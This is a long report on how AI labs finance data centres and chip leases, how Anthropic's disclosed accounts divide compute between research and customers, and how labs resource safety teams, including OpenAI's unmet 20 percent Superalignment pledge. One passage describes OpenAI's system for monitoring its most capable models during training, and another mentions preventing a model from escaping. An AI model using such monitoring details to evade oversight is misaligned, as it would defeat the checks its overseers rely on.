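S&P accepted that combination. It did not count the guarantee as debt because an outside appraisal put the campus's value well above the guarantee's threshold. It acknowledged that the campus's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to include the venture's debt, but thought Meta had enough freedom to leave. Beignet Investor had hired S&P to analyse the deal, so S&P was not disinterested. The appraisal is also least reliable if Meta leaves, because Meta would probably do so after demand for AI had collapsed, when other tenants would have less use for the campus too.

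Moody's took a harsher view than S&P in February 2026. Moody's analyst David Gonzales told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics" of the deal. Moody's said that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, and that more than two-thirds of this was not yet on their balance sheets. Moody's may count such commitments as debt when it rates a company.

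Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts but called the question of control "especially challenging" to audit. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) takes this as a sign that the decision was borderline, and warns that another company's auditor might decide differently. Meta nevertheless used nearly the same terms in El Paso five months later.

Shin's opinion article *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* compares Hyperion with the debts that companies kept off their balance sheets before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison has limits, because Meta discloses its maximum exposure in the notes to its accounts, even though the obligation is not on its balance sheet. Meta (2026) also reported $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

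### The Stargate companies

OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate in January 2025 as a new company that would invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. SoftBank was responsible for its finances and OpenAI for its operations. OpenAI has also used the Stargate name for sites that other companies own. At the first, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its investment partners own the buildings, Oracle rents them, and OpenAI buys computing from Oracle. OpenAI was using part of the site by September 2025.

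In October 2025, OpenAI announced another Stargate site, in Washtenaw County, Michigan. The property developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone have set up RD Michigan Property Owner I to build a 974-megawatt campus there. The credit-rating agency KBRA rated the vehicle's $14 billion of notes BBB. Oracle's cloud subsidiary has leased all four buildings under triple-net leases, which require the tenant to pay taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. Oracle guarantees the leases.

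Oracle's guarantee helps protect the lenders if OpenAI buys less computing than expected, because Oracle would still owe the rent. Oracle would then have to find other customers. Its long-term contract with OpenAI, reportedly worth about $300 billion, would give it a claim against OpenAI, but that claim is worth only as much as OpenAI can pay. KBRA's BBB rating is two notches above junk, as was Oracle's own rating in early 2026, according to IFR. Oracle has much less room for extra debt than Meta.

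### Chip leases at xAI and Anthropic

A vehicle can also own chips without owning the building. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI was raising $20 billion, including up to $12.5 billion of debt, through a vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion. The debt was secured by the chips rather than by xAI as a whole.

In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for a deal of this kind. Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by Valor Equity Partners, was buying $5.4 billion of equipment and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary. Nvidia invested in the fund and so helped pay for a purchase of its own products. The subsidiary, which owes the rent, is now part of SpaceX's group.

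*Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) describes a larger deal, in which Apollo and Blackstone planned to lend roughly $36 billion to a vehicle that would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. The debt would reportedly stay off the balance sheet. It would consist of two layers of senior notes, worth $6 billion and $25 billion, which lenders would recover first, and one layer of junior notes worth $4.5 billion. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, would support their value for the senior lenders. In early June 2026, Smalera found no public confirmation that the deal had closed.

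Anthropic's prospectus lists a five-year, $125.2 billion equipment lease. That is far too much for $36 billion of chips, so the lease is probably a different contract, unless the vehicle grew considerably.

Anthropic also rents computing from a competitor, xAI. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The contract runs until May 2029.

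| Deal | Debt | Tenant | Support for lenders | Latest reported state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperion | $27.3 billion | Meta | Meta's value guarantee | Under construction; rent starts in 2029 |
| El Paso | $12.5 billion | Meta | Meta's value guarantee | Announced July 2026; opens from 2028 |
| Michigan Stargate site | $14 billion | Oracle | Oracle's lease guarantee | Notes rated BBB to finance construction |
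| xAI chip vehicle | $3.5 billion in Apollo's financing | xAI subsidiary | The chips and rent | Financing announced January 2026 |
| Anthropic TPU vehicle | About $36 billion | Anthropic | Broadcom, for senior notes | Closing unconfirmed in June 2026 |

### Why developers use vehicles

Meta said it chose the Hyperion venture for speed and flexibility. The four-year lease lets it leave earlier than an ordinary lease would, although leaving could be expensive if the campus has lost value. Cheaper debt is an unlikely motive, because the bonds offered a higher yield than Meta's usual debt, according to TipRanks' *A Behind-the-Scenes Look at How Meta Raised $30 Billion*, even though S&P rated them only one notch lower. Each extra percentage point of interest on $27.3 billion costs $273 million a year, which Meta's rent has to help cover.

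Sharing risk explains only part of the deal, because Meta's guarantee leaves it with much of the largest risk. A wish to keep debt off its balance sheet explains the terms better. Meta gave up control over remarketing and 80 percent of the ownership, and accepted more expensive financing, but it avoided reporting the debt as its own. A bank analyst told IFR that technology companies "simply want to get the cost" of such projects off their balance sheets.

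Meta could have borrowed the money itself, but it has much more to build. It spent $34.91 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was minus $2.12 billion. Its contractual commitments had reached $454.52 billion, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). Borrowing through a vehicle leaves Meta more of its ordinary borrowing capacity for later projects, provided that rating agencies don't count the vehicle's debt as Meta's.

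When OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic arranged their deals, they were young companies with very large bills and, unlike Meta, no established business to reassure lenders. In Michigan the lenders rely on Oracle's credit, and in the proposed TPU deal the senior lenders would rely partly on Broadcom's. Cheaper debt, or the ability to borrow so much at all, is therefore a more plausible motive for these labs than for Meta.

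### Rent, research and safety testing

Fixed rent raises the revenue a lab needs. Anthropic's contract for Colossus 1 costs $15 billion a year and its equipment lease averages about $25 billion, so together they would cost about $40 billion in a full year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Its sales are growing quickly, but it has to keep them growing or raise more money. By comparison, Meta will pay about $3.1 billion a year in rent for Hyperion, and it took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, mostly from advertising.

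These payments could pressure a lab to release models sooner and assign more chips to paying customers. Moody's warned that large leases reduce a company's financial and operating flexibility, especially if its industry changes quickly. The warning was about creditworthiness, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

Rent reduces how long a lab can wait for revenue from a new model. It doesn't make a delay more expensive, because the lab owes the same amount whether it releases the model in March or June. A lab with ample cash can take three more months for safety tests, but one that needs the revenue to pay its rent may have to shorten the tests or raise money on poor terms.

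More capacity can also help researchers. A lab with a fixed lease saves almost nothing by leaving chips idle, so it has less financial reason to cancel an experiment than a lab that pays for computing by the hour. Long contracts also let researchers plan work that takes months. Owning or leasing enough chips could therefore spare safety teams from having their computing rationed.

This benefit lasts only while the lab has spare capacity, which customers can use up quickly. Anthropic raised its usage limits alongside the SpaceX deal, so at least some of the new capacity went to serving customers. None of the reported lease terms reserves chips for research or safety. The lab's managers still decide who gets the chips, and they have to do so while the lab owes rent.

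## What accounts show about research and serving customers

A lease fixes how much a lab pays for its chips, but not how the lab uses them. Outsiders can get some idea of how they are used from the lab's income statement, which lists revenue and costs over a period. Anthropic published a detailed one because it wanted to sell shares to the public. OpenAI hasn't, although a journalist obtained its 2025 figures. SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta publish results that combine AI with other businesses.

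### How companies sort their costs

Income statements group costs by purpose. Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering what customers have paid for, which at Anthropic is mainly the computing needed to run Claude for them. Research and development covers training runs, experiments, researchers' pay and the computing Anthropic's own staff use when they work with Claude. Sales and marketing covers advertising and sales staff, and at Anthropic it also includes fees to partners who resell Claude. Compute has no line of its own because its cost is split among all three categories, but Anthropic gives a separate total for it.

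Where a company records a cost in its accounts affects how profitable serving customers looks. Businesses can buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bill the customer and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and fees to partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion and its cost of revenue was $2.38 billion, so it kept about 85 cents of each dollar after that cost. If it had counted partner fees as a cost of revenue, it would have kept less than 70 cents.

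Safety work has no line of its own in the accounts either. Research and development would normally include the pay of both researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour and those who make models better at coding. The pay of staff who look for misuse by customers might come under cost of revenue, and that of policy staff under administration. Accounting rules don't require a company to add these amounts together. Investors therefore can't see what Anthropic spent on safety, though they can see the cost of its donation programme, which was $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

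### Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026

At least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A year earlier, the share was about half.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
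| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Share for training, research and internal use, at least | About 51% | 66% |

Anthropic disclosed its total compute cost and its cost of revenue. Tom's Hardware estimated the compute cost of research and internal use by subtracting the cost of revenue and the most that free access could have cost from the total. For 2026, that gives 8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64 = 5.93.

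Anthropic spent $6.62 billion more on compute in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. On these figures, about 71 percent of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and about 21 percent went to serving paying customers. Spending on serving customers still more than doubled, so Anthropic didn't take chips away from them. Over the same period, the cost of serving customers fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents. At the earlier rate, serving customers in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $14.3 billion, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill for those six months.

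More efficient models, better chips and customers who pay more for each task could each have lowered the rate. A shortage of chips may also have held down serving costs. Anthropic said in its prospectus that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, so it would probably have spent more on serving with more chips.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

Tom's Hardware treats the whole cost of revenue as compute. If part of it pays for other things, such as customer support, then serving used less than 27 percent of the compute and research used more. Tom's Hardware also doesn't explain how it reached its upper limit for the cost of free access, but for 2025 the limit almost equals Anthropic's entire sales and marketing expense of $120 million, which suggests that it treated free use as a marketing cost. Both assumptions make the research figure a minimum.

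Internal use could affect the result in the other direction. When an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to write code, the company runs a finished model, just as it does for a customer, but the cost is counted in the remainder with training and experiments. That cost may be large, because Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. The comparison below shows how much the result depends on the cost of internal use.

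| Internal use as a share of the $5.93 billion | Training and research, share of all compute | Running finished models for anyone, share of all compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66% | 34% |
| One-fifth | 53% | 47% |
| Half | 33% | 67% |

Anthropic hasn't said which row is closest to the truth. Much of the code Claude writes is probably for research, so there's a reasonable case for counting that use as research too. But the share spent on creating new models may be considerably lower than the 66 percent.

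Anthropic keeps all its compute in one common pool and hasn't explained how it divides that pool among training runs, experiments and customers' requests. It also records the expense as capacity becomes available, whether or not there is demand for it. It therefore has to choose which department bears the cost of chips while they are idle, and another lab with the same chips and the same work could choose differently.

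### Short-term compute in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the two main reasons Anthropic gave for the loss. The company spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts, and recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

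In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. It spent $18.8 billion on compute, more than half of its operating expenses. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $9.9 billion of that compute spending came in the third quarter. As Anthropic pointed out, revenue grew faster than compute spending over the year, but the reverse was true in the third quarter. Tom's Hardware reported that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The same calculation gives about $1.72 for the third quarter.

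Price cuts contributed to the decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before. She also notes that Anthropic expects to use more expensive short-term compute until data centres dedicated to the company open, and then to replace it with their cheaper capacity.

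Short-term compute also makes it harder to infer how a lab uses its chips from how it spends its money. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on long contracts and $5 billion on short ones, and the short ones cost twice as much per chip. The short contracts then supply only a third of its chips. If the lab uses those chips to serve customers and the rest for research, serving customers takes half of the money but a third of the chips. Anthropic split its third-quarter spending between long and short commitments in roughly this way, but it hasn't disclosed the price difference or which chips it used for which work.

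### Why totals of Anthropic's commitments differ

Anthropic has to reserve most of its computing capacity before it knows how many customers will want it. Dario Amodei said early in 2026 that a lab that misjudged its growth by one year could go bankrupt, according to Hindustan Times. Journalists have therefore closely followed how much Anthropic has promised to spend, but their totals range from a few hundred billion dollars to about $900 billion.

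| Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $320 billion | Obligations in the contract table of the 2 November prospectus, nearly all of them purchase commitments |
| $417 billion | Computing and infrastructure agreements made since the end of 2025, by Bloomberg's count |
| At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade in an earlier confidential draft, as Reuters reported |
| Up to $807 billion | Possible payments under the deals in the October prospectus, by MarketWatch's and The New York Times' counts |
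| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the 10 November prospectus |

Part of the difference is due to timing. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between Anthropic's first two public filings. Anthropic's own total rose from $895.4 billion on 2 November to $900.9 billion eight days later, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported.

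At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for compute and infrastructure. A count of purchase commitments excludes these leases, and their omission probably explains much of the gap between the contract table and Anthropic's overall total. That total also includes contracts signed after the end of September.

The larger press totals include money Anthropic may never pay. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) says that MarketWatch's $807 billion combines firm commitments with potential spending. The Indian Express (2026) says the same of The New York Times' total. For example, both totals include up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, the former xAI. That contract was originally for $1.25 billion a month and will cost about $3.1 billion a month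 once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so the amount Anthropic can't avoid is a small fraction of the maximum. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer because Anthropic owes minimum payments even if it uses none of the capacity.

The $900.9 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1: Most of the Blanks are Filled* (2026). Including these payments would bring the total above $1 trillion.

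The payments due soonest are more useful for judging the pressure on the company. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030 and much of the rest by 2045, but $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. That is nearly twice Anthropic's annualized spending on compute in the third quarter. In October its sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica* (2026). To keep the $70.7 billion to the share of revenue that compute took in the third quarter, Anthropic would need sales of about $122 billion over that year. But it had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could still pay if sales fell well short of $122 billion.

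None of these totals shows how much capacity is for research and how much is for serving customers. A lab would sign the same contracts whether it expected more sales or planned larger training runs.

### OpenAI's reported figures

The technology writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. Most of the difference came from revaluing convertible securities, as it did at Anthropic.

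About half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's computing and owns part of it. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, also accounted for about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent it chips, resell Claude and sell competing models. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, an investor can recover part of its money as payment for computing.

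OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025. Anthropic lost more by that measure in the first nine months of that year, about $2.05, with an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $2.5 billion. Anthropic's loss then fell to about 4 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's operating loss grew. Shao reported that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations in its most recent quarter, about twice its quarterly average for 2025.

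These headline figures don't separate research from serving customers. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated, mostly from press reports, that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. It also concluded that most of the research compute went to experiments, unreleased models and other development work, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI has grown so much since then that these figures don't describe its current spending.

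According to more recent data from Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, compared with threefold at OpenAI (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The data don't show how the companies divide that spending between research and serving customers.

### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

SpaceX made its first profit as a public company in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of its AI business, according to *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026). This doesn't show that the Grok models from the former xAI, now part of SpaceX, have started to make money, because SpaceX also receives rent from Anthropic, which comes to $3.75 billion a quarter even at the original price.

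A profit in SpaceX's AI business may therefore come from renting chips to a competitor that wanted them more than SpaceX's own researchers or customers did. To judge how much SpaceX invests in new models, an outsider would need to separate this rent from sales of Grok, and the cost of the data centres it rents out from the cost of training.

Alphabet's accounts are even harder to use for this purpose. The company records much of the cost of developing Gemini with shared corporate costs, outside the results for its consumer, cloud and long-term businesses. It charges the cost of running Gemini to the businesses that use it, whose results combine that cost with the costs of running search, YouTube and other companies' software. When Google answers a search with a few sentences from Gemini, there is no separate sale to match with the cost of the computing.

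Meta reports most of its AI researchers' costs in the results for its apps, which also need huge numbers of chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Its research and development expense covers all of this work, so a rise could come from work on a new language model or a better advertising system.

Alphabet and Meta own many of their chips. A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over several years, while a company that rents one usually records the rent as an expense during the time it uses the chip. Two labs that did identical work on the same hardware could therefore report different expenses for the same quarter.

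### What a high research share means

Anthropic's sales suggest that a lab might spend most of its compute on research without having to wait years for results. *Anthropic's S-1: Finance Takeaways* (2026), from the newsletter OnlyCFO, reports that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80 percent of the company's third-quarter revenue. An ordinary software company can develop a program once and sell it for years, but Anthropic has to keep replacing its models to keep its customers. Part of its research spending therefore resembles a running cost. As an illustration, OnlyCFO moved half of the research and development expense into cost of revenue, which reduced the share of revenue left after that cost from 85 percent to 55.5 percent. It chose half arbitrarily, but the true share is unlikely to be zero.

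Competition could produce the same accounts. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its competitors if it fails. Anthropic added in the November amendment that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. A lab with this plan would put as much compute as it could into research, even if its managers would prefer the whole industry to move more slowly.

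Anthropic's choice is more revealing because it was short of chips and had customers waiting. In the first half of 2026, it earned $6.84 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If it had moved a tenth of the compute used for research and internal work, about $0.59 billion, to waiting customers, revenue would have been about $2 billion higher even at half that rate. Anthropic seems to have given up considerable immediate income, presumably because it expected better models to earn more later.

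This argument assumes that the same chips could have done either job. A training run needs thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections between them, while smaller groups of chips in many places can handle customers' requests. If Anthropic's spare capacity was unsuitable for serving customers, or arrived before the software to use it was ready, the high research share was partly an accident of what the company had bought a year or more earlier. The next few quarters should help show which explanation is right, as SpaceX expects to deliver its full capacity in December 2026. If the share of compute used to serve customers rises quickly after that, a lack of suitable chips was probably holding it down. If Anthropic puts most of the new capacity into research while demand still exceeds supply, the preference for research is real.

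A company without Anthropic's charter can also devote a high share of its compute to research. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about 70 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2024, slightly more than Anthropic's minimum for early 2026. The two labs have different owners and safeguards for their missions, but both were trying to build the next leading model.

These accounts also don't show how much a lab spends on safety. Anthropic would have reported the same research and development expense whether it had used 1 percent of the $5.93 billion for safety experiments (about $59 million) or 20 percent (about $1.2 billion).

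## Pledges, teams and staff accounts on safety resources

Outsiders have to look beyond a lab's financial accounts for signs of what resources its safety teams receive. They can compare the company's promises with what its staff say happened, track who runs the teams, and count the teams' members and papers. The best-documented case is OpenAI, which once included a specific figure in its promise.

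### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend, and the team would look for ways to do this with systems much more intelligent than humans. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had run the company's earlier alignment team. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

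The words "secured to date" limit the promise to a fixed amount. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023, a fifth of that would be 20 units. If capacity later grew to 500 units, the same 20 units would be 4 percent of it.

OpenAI also never explained how it would spread the compute over the four years, according to one person familiar with the team's work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The person said it was unclear whether the company meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or very little until the fourth year. The comparison below assumes that capacity grows from 100 units in the first year to 200, 350 and 500 in the next three.

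| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5.7% | 4% | 7% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 20 units in total, nearly all in year 4 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| A fifth of all capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last reading is the most generous and fits the wording least well, but it was an easy one to reach. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

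### What the team received

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and had found it harder and harder to do its research.

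Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra chips between budgets. Managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it couldn't pursue its more ambitious ideas.

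Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. A sixth said it had existed from the start. They agreed that only Sutskever had enough influence to argue for the team's chips, which means the team's share depended on one executive's standing even though OpenAI had publicly promised it.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The agreements may have silenced other critics, but they may also have silenced departing staff who thought the complaints were exaggerated and didn't want to discuss the company at all.

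Later accounts partly repeat the same evidence. OODA Loop relayed a report from a team member, who could have been one of Kahn's sources. The OpenAI Files, a dossier that two watchdog groups published in 2025, draws on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts, according to Fortune (2025). A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 added new evidence, partly from previously unseen internal documents. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. That is well below the first-year share if the pledged compute were split evenly across the years, but it doesn't strictly contradict the reading that nearly all of it would come in the fourth year.

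OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. They were defending a different research programme, and they didn't explain the missing compute.

In July 2024 five American senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI would honour the pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold it (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He added that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated the point in a post that NDTV reproduced.

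The original text gives Kwon some support, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But it reserved the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", whereas the 2024 version covers any safety effort. That could include the filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous answers, which OpenAI would need for its product anyway. Altman's post also dropped the words "secured to date", so a reader could take it as a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, including what it secured later.

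The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the narrowest version of the pledge. To prove that it had, the company would have to publish how much compute it had in July 2023, how much it has since used for safety, and which work it counted as safety.

In August 2026, OpenAI published a different 20 percent figure, after expanding the system that monitors its most capable models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company didn't say how much of its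 total compute is monitored. If monitored work takes a tenth of the total, for example, monitoring adds 2 percent.

### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI has since dissolved or divided several other teams that worked on long-term risks. The AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the work passed to OpenAI's chief economist, and Brundage didn't say where the other staff would go.

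Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, testified about this at the Musk trial in May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), OpenAI offered members of the team the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She said the mission would be hard to achieve without such work. The newspaper also reported that she learned in late 2024 that Superalignment had ended, but press reports from May 2024 are more reliable for the date it ended because journalists wrote them at the time.

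The Mission Alignment team ended in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July, according to Gizmodo.

Safety staff who work on current models belong to a larger group called safety systems. Johannes Heidecke took over this group in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to help found Thinking Machines Lab. He announced his departure in July 2026, as OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety".

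Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, a new post. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent head of safety systems. Saachi Jain filled the job in the meantime, and by August the company was calling her its head of safety. She reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (aidatumpoint).

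OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that the two sides mostly agree that a senior person in an existing team handles each type of risk, but disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. Job titles can't settle that, but evidence of a shared budget or a joint assessment of each new model would help.

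Several other safety leaders left OpenAI that summer, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. The chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left too, so the timing may not reflect a loss of interest in safety. A source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Departures alone can't show whether people left because they lacked resources, lost an argument or did their jobs badly.

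David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches before he quit, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He explained his departure in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, writing that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary as it moved from one launch to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he criticised OpenAI for fixing problems only after they appear. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

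Leike mainly lacked compute, while Robinson described a lack of time and backup systems. More compute for alignment research would have helped with Leike's problem but might have done little for Robinson's.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, to lead a new team, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024). TechCrunch reported that he would answer to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Later that year Kaplan also became responsible for the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. So alignment researchers at Anthropic, like those at OpenAI now, worked under the executive in charge of research. But Kaplan is also one of the seven founders who vote Anthropic's special share, and Chen has no comparable power at OpenAI.

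In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This is stronger evidence than a plan to hire more people, because the company gave up the product work those engineers would have done. But the three fields are only partly about safety. Better security makes it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape, while reliability includes keeping Claude running for paying customers. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the group costs $150 million a year, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026. A company can therefore move many people without much change in how it divides its chips.

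Google DeepMind has been clearer than most labs about how many people work on safety. Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of its work on AGI safety and alignment, wrote in August 2024 that the team's size could be put at anywhere from 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted, excluding staff who work on present-day harms. The team had grown by more than a third that year. It was part of DeepMind itself, unlike the responsibility team that Google has since moved to global affairs.

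Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members into its generative AI group, according to The Information. Meta said this would help them work on the products directly.

At xAI, several people responsible for safety left around the start of 2026. A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that the safety organisation was effectively dead. Elon Musk answered that safety was everyone's job. A company could mean this sincerely, but if it has no safety team or budget, outsiders have little way to check.

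| Company | Where safety staff work | Who they report to | Public figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety systems, alignment, and leads for each type of risk | Jain, then Glaese, then Chen | About 25 people in Superalignment when it ended |
| Anthropic | Research teams, with security and misuse staff elsewhere | Kaplan, for alignment research in 2024 | About 150 engineers moved in August 2026 |
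| Google DeepMind | AGI safety and alignment team; responsibility staff now in global affairs | DeepMind's leaders, and Google's global affairs department | 30 to 50 people in 2024; about 90 in responsibility |
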